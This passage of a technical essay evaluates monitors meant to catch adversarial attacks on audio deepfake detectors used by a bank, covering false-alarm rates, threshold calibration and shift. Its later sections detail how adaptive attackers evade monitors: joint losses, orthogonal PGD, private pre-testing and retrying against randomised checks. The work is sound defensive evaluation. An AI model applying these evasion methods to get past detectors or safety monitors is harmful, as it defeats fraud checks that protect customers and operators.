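The AASIST monitor shows the same pattern. The 73% comes mostly from a misplaced threshold, and moving the threshold fixes it. The drop from 0.987 to 0.851 comes from a real overlap between processed and attacked clips, which no threshold can remove. The 61% is what remains after the threshold is corrected.

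The choice of comparison also decides which detector seems easier to monitor:

| Monitor | AUROC, untouched audio | AUROC, processed audio | False alarms on processed audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, embedding | 0.987 | 0.851 | 73% |
| SSL-AASIST, a late pooling layer | 0.823 | 0.920 | 2.5% |

The AASIST monitor ranks first when tested against untouched audio but second against processed audio. Processing raises the AASIST monitor's suspicion scores for ordinary clips but tends to lower the SSL-AASIST monitor's scores. Every phone call is compressed in some way, so a bank should give much more weight to the test against processed audio.

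A developer could make a worse mistake by using untouched audio to choose where to place the monitor. On that audio, a monitor on one layer of SSL-AASIST's speech network reached an AUROC of 0.967, well above the one on the pooling layer. But at a threshold set on untouched audio, monitors on all 24 layers of the speech network flagged every processed clip.

A monitor may also tolerate one harmless change but flag another. One on AASIST's fixed filters flagged 90.3% of MP3 clips but only 3.0% of clips with added noise. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that its image monitor does not mistake natural corruption for an attack, and supports this with an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.99 on Gaussian noise. The benchmark it used also includes blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, and a good result on noise is weak evidence of how the monitor handles those.

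### Ten attacks in 100,000 calls

A detection rate of 61% at 5% false alarms may sound usable. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are attacked. The monitor catches about 6 of the 10 and raises about 5,000 false alarms on the other 99,990. The share of alarms that are correct is:

share correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of calls that are attacked, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With π = 0.0001, d = 0.61 and f = 0.05, about one alarm in 820 is correct. Even a monitor that caught all ten attacks at the same false-alarm rate would be right only about once in 500 alarms. For one alarm in ten to be correct at the current detection rate, false alarms would have to fall to about 0.055% of calls, roughly a ninetieth of the present rate. With a threshold that strict, the monitor would probably also miss many more attacks.

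Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the right threshold. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compute the accuracy of an image classifier and its monitor together for different attack rates:

A = (1 − p) · (accuracy on clean inputs) + p · (accuracy on attacked inputs)

The probability that an input is attacked is p. A flagged clean image counts as an error, and a flagged attacked image counts as a success. In their test with the fast gradient sign method, the best threshold depended heavily on p:

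| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | A, if 0.1% of inputs are attacked | A, if half are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.8% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 90.9% |

When attacks are rare, the strictest of the monitor's thresholds scores highest. But the classifier alone labelled 92.5% of clean images and 25.8% of attacked ones correctly, which gives 92.4% overall at the 0.1% attack rate, so by this measure the bank would do best without a monitor.

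Accuracy gives a missed theft and an unnecessary check equal weight, so the bank has to put a price on each. If a human agent's check costs €5, then 5,000 false alarms cost €25,000 a day, or about €4,100 for each attack caught. The monitor pays for itself only if the average loss from an attack would be higher than that, which is plausible for a bank that moves large sums by phone but unlikely for one that handles small payments. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker. With one attack in 10,000 calls, that cost ratio would have to be about 820 to justify this monitor.

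The number of attacks caught may also understate the monitor's value. When Gavin_Lee attacked AASIST and its monitor together, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.088, far worse than guessing. But the attack's success rate against AASIST also fell, from 92.2% to 13.0%, a reduction of 86%. A monitor can therefore be judged by how much evading it weakens an attack, as well as by its detection rate. This result covers only one detector and one kind of attack, and a longer or better-tuned search might recover some of the lost success. An attacker also has no reason to evade a monitor if the bank has learned to ignore its alarms.

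### Setting the threshold on the right calls

A bank can choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a target rate α. Yun and colleagues describe the standard rule:

1. Collect n ordinary inputs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 99 calls and a target of 5%, k is 95, so the bank flags any call that scores above the 95th lowest calibration score. A new ordinary call is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and only five of them lie above the threshold. The guarantee therefore holds however the scores are distributed, but only if new calls are exchangeable with the calibration calls.

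The rule also shows how much data a low false-alarm rate requires. For a target of 0.05%, the bank needs at least 1,999 ordinary calls, because with fewer, even the highest score among them is too low a threshold to guarantee that rate. Small samples are unreliable even for a 5% target. When Yun and colleagues set the threshold with 100 images, the false-alarm rate on new images had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across samples, compared with 0.25 points when they used 2,500 images.

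More data of the wrong kind does not help. Yun and colleagues' monitor reconstructs the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one, and measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image changes slightly. They set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, then altered the images in harmless ways.

| Harmless change | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, threshold reset for this change |
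|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Resetting the threshold fixed every case, but the bank has to know which changes to expect. In a related experiment, a threshold set on noisy images wrongly flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. A threshold set on a mixture of all three kept false alarms between 4% and 6% on each. Covering more kinds of ordinary input can also mean missing more attacks, as the detection rate was 96% with a threshold set on cropped images but 88% with the mixture. The experiment compared each altered image with its clean original, which a working monitor does not have, so it shows the effect of the calibration data better than it predicts performance in use.

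Deepfake detectors have the same problem with compression. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe a series of monitors that they built after a competition in which they had attacked such detectors themselves. Their first monitor cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight detectors changed. In the pilot test it reached an AUROC of 0.981. On the competition's 24,404 test images, false alarms depended on how heavily the image seemed to have been compressed:

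| Estimated JPEG quality | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 90 or higher | 6.7% |
| 80 to 90 | 10.5% |
| 70 to 80 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 70 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 60 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 87.2% |

JPEG compression changed the eight detectors' outputs in almost the same pattern as an attack did. At a bank, customers with the worst phone connections could therefore set off most of the alarms.

The second monitor combined Mahalanobis distances from five layers of a network. With 100 images in each category, it perfectly separated attacked images from genuine, synthetic and compressed ones. For the full test set, the team recomputed the usual activations from a larger and more varied collection. The average distance grew almost sevenfold, and the old decision rule no longer fitted. The monitor then detected none of the 1,002 attacked images that the team had made. Five attempts to repair it raised detection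 to at most 4.4%.

Their third monitor applied a light smoothing filter and measured how much one detector's pre-softmax output changed. With the best of six detectors, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the image source. After moderate JPEG compression, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. A new threshold would not be enough here, because compression had weakened the signal.

*Discerning the Chaos* (2024) instead treats accidental noise as a separate class, so that the monitor learns to tell it apart from an attack. This seems sensible for a phone line, but it requires examples of the accidental noise that occurs in customers' calls.

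### Confidence on unfamiliar speech

Many systems send a case to a human when the detector's confidence is low. In the audit, this worked well on familiar data. On new clips from AASIST's own collection, the detector's confidence distinguished its errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.659 for the best internal monitor.

Gavin_Lee had expected the opposite, and an early analysis seemed to confirm it because it scored confidence only on successful attacks. An attack succeeds when it pushes the detector's score across the decision boundary, so the analysis selected clips using the same score it then tested as a way to detect errors. This excluded attacks that left the score on the correct side. A bank may reasonably want to know how many successful attacks a confidence threshold would catch, but that number does not show whether confidence reveals mistakes in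 general. When the audit treated natural errors separately, confidence detected them better than every internal monitor did.

The results were different on unfamiliar speech. On ASVspoof 5, a newer collection, AASIST wrongly rejected 702 genuine clips and wrongly accepted only 64 fake ones. SSL-AASIST made 576 errors, all rejections of genuine speech. The table shows how well confidence separated errors from correct answers, first for all clips and then for genuine clips only.

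| Detector on ASVspoof 5 | AUROC, all clips | AUROC, genuine clips only |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.656 | 0.339 |
| SSL-AASIST | 0.866 | 0.582 |

The first column overstates how well both detectors' confidence identifies their errors. Almost all the errors are on genuine clips and many of the correct answers are on fake ones, so any difference in confidence between genuine and fake speech counts as skill at finding errors. Among genuine clips alone, AASIST was usually more confident when it was wrong. Its confidence in its false rejections averaged 0.93 and was above 0.9 for 78.5% of them. A bank that sent only uncertain calls to a human agent would therefore have automatically turned away most of the genuine customers AASIST misjudged.

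Monitors that test well do worse in use because unfamiliar recording conditions can move the scores of a whole class at once. If the scores of genuine speech drop a little, some customers fall near the threshold and look uncertain, but if the scores drop a lot, most customers fall far below it and look like obvious fakes.

Both detectors failed on genuine speech, but for different reasons. Gavin_Lee first moved the threshold, then refitted the weighted sum that turns the embedding into a decision, and measured the remaining errors on separate data.

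| Repair | AASIST, error rate | SSL-AASIST, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| New threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| New weights for the embedding | 23.0% | 3.0% |

SSL-AASIST still ranked the clips well, and moving the threshold for "genuine" from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.0003 removed most of its errors. AASIST's embedding had lost much of the difference between genuine and fake speech, and neither repair could restore it.

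SSL-AASIST may owe some of its advantage to overlapping data, because its speech network was pretrained on a collection from which ASVspoof 5 takes its genuine speech. Gavin_Lee proposed avoiding this overlap by testing the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings of public figures. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, had already run such a test in June. The equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 4.2% on ASVspoof 5, but the threshold was again the larger problem. The detector's equal error rate on the original data was only 0.21%, but at the threshold chosen on that data, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the fakes.

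An equal error rate hides this because it is calculated at the best threshold for the new data, and finding that threshold takes labelled examples. Zhou and Wang tried seven ways to correct the detector without labels. They proved that stretching or shifting all the scores in the same way cannot change the equal error rate, because the clips stay in the same order. It can only change which clips score above a fixed threshold.

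The most successful correction on In-the-Wild treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and put the threshold between them. It reduced false rejections from 78.7% to 47.3%. On another collection, in which 96% of the clips were fake, it accepted every fake because both quarters were almost all fakes. At a bank, by contrast, even the bottom quarter would come almost entirely from customers, so the method could lead the bank to reject many of them.

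Averages can also hide unequal errors. In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in audio deepfake detection, resetting the thresholds gave women and men the same false-alarm rate, about 3.8% in one configuration. But when most of the training speech came from women, the detection rate for fakes fell from 97–99% to 84–92%. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) isolates the effect of language by keeping the detector, speech generator and threshold fixed. A bank could run the same kind of test on its own customers' languages and accents.

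Gavin_Lee asked nine questions about the inner workings of both detectors. Three had the same answer for both, three had opposite answers, one depended on the data and two did not apply to the second detector. In both detectors, evidence that a clip was fake survived inside the model after an attack had changed the verdict to "genuine", which is encouraging for internal monitors. A simple classifier reading an intermediate layer of AASIST still recognised 86.5% of these clips as fake. On unfamiliar speech, however, the share of clips with this evidence fell from about 82% near AASIST's input to 9% at the embedding, so a monitor that reads the embedding could have little evidence to use.

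### Attacks that were not in the training data

A monitor that learns from examples of attacks may miss a new kind, as the explanation-map monitor did with Square Attack. The bank could retrain its monitor, but it may have only a few confirmed examples when a new attack appears.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MetaAdvDet*, trained a monitor to learn from such a handful. Their method, called meta-learning, practises on thousands of small tasks, each with clean images and images from one randomly chosen attack:

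1. Copy the main network.
2. Train the copy briefly on a few labelled images from the task.
3. Test the copy on other images from the same task.
4. Adjust the main network so that future copies will make fewer errors after such brief training.

The main network thus learns a starting point from which a little training improves it a lot. When a new attack appears, the owner trains it briefly on the few available examples.

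The team trained the monitor on nine attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and tested it on five others. These included DeepFool, attacks that shift pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and attacks that alter an image's colours. The monitor received either one or five examples each of attacked and clean images. The table compares its F1 scores with those of an ordinary network trained on the same kinds of attack and given the same examples.

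| Dataset | Ordinary network, 1 / 5 examples | MetaAdvDet, 1 / 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.79 |

With one example, the monitor's F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 0.69, barely above the 0.67 it would have scored by never raising an alarm. That baseline is high because the score treats clean images as the class to find, and half the images in each test were clean. Five examples helped much more. The score reached 0.92 against the attack that shifts pixels, but only 0.74 against NewtonFool, another gradient-based attack.

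A bank would also have to find those five examples. At the operating point above, the monitor would raise about 820 false alarms for each confirmed attack, and it might miss the new attack altogether. Examples are more likely to come from fraud that customers report or attacks that the bank generates itself.

More recent monitors for images aim to detect new attacks without further training, and their results look much better. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained on one attack at a time and tested on seven others. A monitor trained only on the fast gradient sign method averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. All eight attacks use the classifier's gradient, though, and several are direct variations on the fast gradient sign method. Even among these attacks, some pairings of training and test attacks did worse,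 with F1 scores of about 0.94.

Other tests use a wider range of attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) measures general properties of the image instead of the classifier's activations. It reports consistently strong results across 16 pairings of different training and test attacks, from one-step gradient attacks to Carlini–Wagner. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that was trained only on PGD and still performed well on four other attacks, although one of them, AutoAttack, includes versions of PGD. These studies make it likely that many attacks on images share traces that a monitor can learn. They provide less evidence about attacks that work in a completely different way, and none about speech.

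A monitor may also rank a new attack correctly and still fail at its old threshold. *What You Train Is What You Get* found this in audio deepfake detection. When a threshold calibrated for one attack was used against another, more than 70% of genuine speech set off a false alarm. This is likely because the threshold depends on the scores of both the genuine speech and the fakes used to set it. If those fakes scored unusually high for "genuine", the threshold has to be high to stop them, and a lot of genuine speech falls below it.

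The owner can avoid attack examples entirely. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) builds its suspicion score from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and needs neither attacked images for training nor access to the classifier. Yun and colleagues' monitor also learns only from ordinary images. Such monitors don't rely on known attacks, which can go out of date, but they depend more on how well they represent ordinary inputs. Yun and colleagues' monitor detected 99% of PGD attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but with a threshold set on the same kind of clean images, it flagged nearly four in five harmlessly pixelated ones.

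## What happens when the attacker knows about the monitor?

An attacker who knows that the bank runs a monitor will try to fool both models with the same call. Starting from a cloned recording x, the attacker needs an altered version x′ that meets three conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, detector(x′) = "genuine", monitor(x′) < τ

ε is the perturbation budget and τ is the monitor's alarm threshold. Searching for such an input is called an adaptive attack. The monitor helps against this attacker only if the last condition rules out most of the inputs that would otherwise work, or at least makes the rest hard to find.

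### A failed attack proves little

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten monitors they had collected from seven papers (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). Even against a strong attack that ignored the monitor, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. The subnetwork by Metzen and colleagues detected 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected only 81% of attacks by their own method, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. Attacks designed to evade it required changes 34% larger than attacks that ignored it, but people still could not see the changes.

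One monitor worked only because of a quirk in its test data. Images in MNIST have blank borders, and typical attacks put faint values there. The monitor detected those values, so an attacker could avoid it by leaving the borders unchanged. The monitor did not work at all on CIFAR-10 photographs.

One monitor ran the classifier many times, switching off random neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried to fool the classifier and the monitor together, but the monitor still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to the formula their attack was minimising, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time.

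Designers who test their own monitors have less reason than an attacker to try again when a first attack fails. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tuned to the defence it targets.

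Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identified a common reason why joint attacks fail. The usual attack adds up one loss for each model and searches for an input with a low total. It can reach a low total mostly by making the monitor extremely confident that the input is clean, and still fail because the classifier gives the correct label.

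They designed an attack that avoids this waste and evaded four published monitors, including the one that Sperl and colleagues had built on dense-layer activations. Each monitor's AUROC fell below 0.5. Another of the four had an AUROC of 0.994 against a simple one-step attack, and its original paper reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same budget and a 5% false-alarm rate, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time.

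Some recent studies give the attacker access to both the detector and the monitor. *USAD* (2026) describes such a test, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify in a similar way. Even with this access, a test can be weak if the attack is poor.

### Training a verifier on attacks against itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a monitor, which they call a verifier, on attacks aimed at the monitor itself. The verifier starts as a copy of an image classifier and, like the classifier, outputs a probability for every class rather than a label of "attacked" or "clean". The classifier stays fixed while the verifier is trained.

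For each training image x with true label y, the researchers choose a false label r. They then search within the budget for an altered image u that makes this sum small:

L_classifier(u, r) − L_verifier(u, y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

L is a loss that is low when a model gives the stated label a high probability. A low L_classifier(u, r) means the classifier outputs the false label. Because of the minus sign, the attack favors images on which the verifier gives the true label a low probability. G is small when the image's activations inside the classifier resemble the patterns typical of clean images from class r, which the researchers call signatures.

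The verifier then learns by reducing a different sum:

L_verifier(x, y) + 1.5 · L_verifier(u, y) + 0.5 · KL(classifier(x) ‖ verifier(x))

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the last term keeps the verifier's predictions close to the classifier's on clean images. The term for recovering the true label from the attacked image has the largest weight. As the verifier improves, the search has to find harder images.

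This is adversarial training applied to the second model, and as usual it reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier labelled 85.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. The classifier still supplies the labels, so the system keeps its accuracy on the clean images that the verifier accepts. But the verifier must itself be a robust classifier, which fits the researchers' remark that detection can be as difficult as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

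In use, the system no longer needs the signatures. The classifier outputs a label ŷ, and the verifier's probability for that label gives the suspicion score:

A(x) = 1 − p_verifier(ŷ | x)

Each label has its own threshold, which is the score that 95% of clean calibration images with that label stay below. If fewer than 20 calibration images received a label, the system uses one threshold computed from all of them. An invented example for the bank shows what separate thresholds do:

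| Detector's label | Verifier's probability for that label | A | Threshold for that label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Alarm |
| Synthetic | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | No alarm |
| Synthetic | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No alarm |

In this example, the verifier usually assigns a high probability to the label "genuine", so a probability of 0.55 is suspicious. Its probabilities for the label "synthetic" are often close to 0.50, so even a slight disagreement with that label is normal. A single threshold of 0.50 would miss the suspicious call and flag the last call. But few ordinary calls would be labelled "synthetic", so the bank would probably have to add unaltered synthetic clips to its calibration set.

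The researchers tested the verifier on three image datasets. Each test used 1,000 altered images that had already made the classifier output the false label the attacker chose. The verifier's false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. The table shows the share of these altered images that also passed the verifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (used in training) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
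| APGD | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, refined against the verifier | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The first three attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, the same limit as in training. The researchers also used PGD to attack four older kinds of monitor directly: largest probability, energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance and a simple classifier that reads activations. Between 97% and 100% of these attacks got past them. The verifier is a clear improvement, although more than half the attacks still got past it.

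Nearly all of the improvement came from the adaptive training. Removing it in one CIFAR-10 comparison raised the share of attacks that passed from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images but slightly easier to evade. On CIFAR-10, 57.2% of PGD attacks passed with the signatures and 51.1% passed without them.

The Carlini–Wagner attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 3.0 instead of limiting each value. The poor results on two datasets may partly reflect a larger budget as well as a different norm. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a length of:

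(8/255) · √3,072 ≈ 1.74

The attacker could therefore make changes about 1.7 times as long as any the verifier had seen in training. An STL-10 image normally has 27,648 values, which gives a maximum training length of 5.2. If the images stayed at that size, the attacker's limit of 3.0 was below that maximum, which would help explain why the verifier did better there. In any case, a fraudster does not have to keep to the norm the bank chose for training.

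Even the 57% figure may understate the risk. An attacker who has both models can test recordings privately and call the bank only with one that passes. If 57% of recordings pass, the attacker needs to test fewer than two on average, and a voice-cloning program can produce as many as needed. The verifier offers more protection when the attacker must get one particular input through.

### A near-perfect result from 2024

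Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, reported much better results with a simpler monitor, a separate image network that output "attacked" or "clean". After ordinary training, it had an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD attacks that didn't target it, but joint attacks succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on average at a 5% false-alarm rate. They then trained the monitor further on joint attacks, computing new ones as it learned, and the average success rate fell to between 0% and 2%.

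Both studies used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but attackers in the 2024 study could change each colour value by up to twice as much, which should have made evasion easier. The 2024 monitor may have done better because it only had to detect traces of an attack, an easier task than the verifier's, which was to recover the true label.

The 2024 test was also narrower. It used the attack from training and one close relative, both developed by Bryniarski and colleagues and limited by the same norm. The attacks may also have got stuck. Lapid and colleagues show that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps and stayed high, which they take as a sign of robustness. The same pattern can result from gradient masking, where the monitor's gradient no longer points the attacker in a useful direction even though inputs that fool both models exist nearby.

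The step size may have made this worse. The team reports a step of 0.03 for PGD, nearly half the total budget of 0.063. If the joint attacks used the same step, they could not easily make the fine adjustments needed to fool both models. Smaller steps, other norms and gradient-free attacks would test this. Someone other than the designers should confirm the near-zero success rate, because the success rate against an earlier monitor went from a reported 2% to 100%.

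### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who knows about the monitor has to fool the detector while also keeping the monitor's score low. This can make the attack succeed less often, require a larger change to the input, take more computing time or do less damage. In Gavin_Lee's audit of AASIST, the attack's success rate was 86% lower. But the explanation-map monitor for deepfakes failed on almost every frame when an attack targeted both the detector and the monitor.

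Forcing attackers to make larger changes helps only if a person or another check is likely to notice them. The dropout monitor from the 2017 survey forced attackers to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see them. On MNIST, the changes were only 1.8 times as large, yet they came close to being visible.

In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) measured how much damage an attacker gives up to evade a monitor. They attacked models that predict the next few camera frames before a robot acts. A planner or safety check may rely on this prediction to decide what the robot should do. The attacker slightly alters the current camera image to make the prediction wrong. The researchers defined damage as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the corrupted prediction and the normal one, so 0 means that the two point in the same direction.

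The monitor uses the prediction model, which creates its imagined frames by gradually removing noise. The monitor runs the noise-removal step again on the finished frames and measures how much they change. Natural-looking frames change little. Against attackers who did not try to evade it, the monitor reached an AUROC of 1.00 at the larger budgets.

The researchers then let the attacker trade damage against the monitor's score. A higher λ gives more weight to hiding.

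| λ | Damage | Monitor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

At the highest λ, hiding from the monitor cut the attack's damage by 77%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence holds, because an imagined future that looks natural to the model can't also be badly corrupted. This mechanism is plausible, but the attacker doesn't need the highest λ. At λ = 2, the monitor was already worse than guessing and the attack kept 56% of its damage, so a fair estimate of the damage lost by hiding is closer to 44% than to 77%.

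The remaining damage also mattered. Another experiment used a check that rejects an imagined future if its damage exceeds 0.1. By that standard, 0.156 is still serious, while 0.064 is acceptable. The trade-off test covered only four tasks and gave an AUROC but no operating point.

### When the remaining damage matters

An attack that corrupts a robot's predictions does not always make it fail its tasks. In the same robot study, one system that uses the predicted future as just one internal signal completed 97.8% of its tasks normally and 96.6% under a strong attack, because new camera images kept correcting its mistakes. Another system, which uses predicted futures to choose between possible actions, fell from 11 successes in 20 attempts to 1 in 20 after a tiny change to the image.

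Even that failure may not have come from the planner's trust in the prediction. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the altered image only to the part that ranks imagined futures, and the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts. They did not run the monitor-evading attack on the planner, so it is unclear whether damage of 0.064, or even 0.156, would make a robot fail.

At a bank, the outcome is closer to all or nothing, because the caller either gets access to the money or does not. The evasion cost then matters through the success rate, and the attacker can choose how much effort to put into hiding. If an attack fools the detector with probability s and the monitor catches a share d of those attacks, the overall success rate is:

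success = s · (1 − d)

Suppose an attack that ignores the monitor has s = 0.90 and d = 0.60, so it succeeds 36% of the time. An attack that hides completely might have d = 0 but s = 0.13, and so succeed only 13% of the time. The attacker would do better not to hide, even though the monitor catches most of the attempts, so the monitor has cut the success rate from 90% to 36%, not to 13%.

These invented numbers are close to the AASIST results, so the 86% reduction in that audit probably overstates how much the monitor would reduce fraud. An attacker might also find a compromise between the two strategies that does better than either. A fair measure of the monitor's value would compare the attacker's best overall success rate with and without the monitor.

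Whether a lower success rate prevents theft also depends on how often the fraudster can try. If a successful call brings in €50,000 and an attempt costs €500, the fraudster profits as long as more than 1% of attempts succeed. A drop from 90% to 36% would reduce the bank's losses if the number of attempts stayed the same, but the fraudster could call more often. The drop protects the bank much more if every alarm blocks the targeted account or exposes the person who would receive the money.

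### How much secrecy helps

The bank can keep the monitor's weights secret. Carlini and Wagner tested how much this helps by training two copies of the Metzen monitor, each on a different half of a set of training images. The attacker knew the classifier and one monitor, but had to evade the other. On MNIST, 84% of the attacks worked on the unseen monitor, and 98% did when the changes to the images were 28% larger.

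Another of the ten monitors compares an image's activations with those of training images. An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well against it as one who knew the monitor completely. Hiding the weights therefore does little against an attacker who knows the design and has similar data.

The attacker in these tests had two advantages that someone attacking a bank might not have. Handwritten digits are public, whereas recordings of a bank's customers are much harder to get, and a substitute trained on other speech might be less accurate. The attacker also knew which kind of monitor to build. A bank loses little by keeping details of its monitor private, and doing so will probably stop less capable attackers.

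But secrecy is hard to restore once lost. A bank can't replace a stolen monitor as easily as a stolen password, because if it retrains the monitor on similar data, many attacks on the old version will probably work on the new one too.

### How much randomness helps

A monitor can also vary at random, so the attacker never knows exactly which version will judge a call. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to both the training and the use of a model that combines many decision trees, which made it more robust on intrusion-detection and spam data. The dropout monitor also relied on randomness, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. To evade it reliably, their attack had to work for many random settings at once, so it had to make larger changes to the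 input.

Randomness has a drawback if the attacker can try again. Suppose a random monitor catches a particular recording 90% of the time. If the fraudster plays the same recording in ten calls and the monitor makes a fresh random choice each time, the chance that it catches all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Suppose a monitor makes a random decision on each call and catches a spoofed recording 90% of the time. An attacker who plays the same recording in ten independent calls has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A fixed monitor that catches 90% of recordings gives each recording the same result every time, so repeating a failed one does not help. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call the advantage of repeating an attack against a random monitor the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until they get what they want (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders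 Evaluators*, 2023).

They also tested whether randomness made three well-known image defences robust, by fixing the random choices in advance and repeating the attacks. Two of the defences stayed about as robust as before, though one of them had to average over at least five noisy copies of each image. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but returned to its original level when the system rotated through three. Most of the protection therefore came from averaging or cleaning the images.

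Lucas and colleagues studied classifiers, but the argument about retries applies to any random verdict, including a monitor's. A bank can reduce the risk from retries by blocking an account after the first alarm or by checking its call log for repeated recordings. If it allows unlimited attempts, a fixed monitor is safer than an equally accurate random one.

### What a credible test must report

A convincing test starts with evidence that the attack works. The testers should report how often it fools the detector alone, confirm that every altered input stays within the budget, and include the monitor's score in the attack. They should try several balances between fooling the detector and evading the monitor. As the budget grows, success should approach 100%, because with a large enough budget the attacker could replace the clone with a genuine recording. If success stays low, the attack is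 probably broken.

A monitor that makes random choices needs an extra check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing those choices and attacking that version first. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness stopped it, probably a fault in the attack. Once the attack succeeds, testers can restore the randomness gradually and track how the success rate changes.

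The results should include a practical operating point. Bryniarski and colleagues report the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the monitor at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 5%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms. At that rate, the *Learning to Verify* monitor caught only 22% to 29% of PGD attacks, compared with 39% to 47% at 5% false alarms. If hiding from the monitor reduces the damage an attack does, the results should show the whole trade-off, including how much damage remains at the point where the monitor stops working.

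The test should also cover more than one dataset, norm and type of attack, including at least one attack that wasn't used in training. For a bank, this means testing attacks on speech that has passed through a phone line, and limiting distortion to what a caller could use without raising suspicion. Finally, other researchers need the code to design their own attacks. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten monitors in the 2017 survey to test them, because those monitors came without code.

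## Is spotting an attack easier than resisting it?

Spotting an attack should be easier than resisting it, but this holds only in part when the monitor receives the same audio as the detector and nothing else. The monitor only has to detect that something is wrong with a call, while the detector has to label the call correctly despite the tampering. Similarly, a bank clerk can often see that somebody has altered the amount on a cheque without being able to tell what the original amount was. Many designers of monitors have started from this intuition.

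### The watchdog objection

*Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021), a blog post by Evidently AI, a company that makes model-monitoring software, gives the practical case against a second model. Suppose the bank records its detector's mistakes and trains a second model, a "watchdog", to predict them. The watchdog can learn to do this only if the mistakes follow a pattern, and in that case the bank could retrain the detector on the same records to remove the mistakes.

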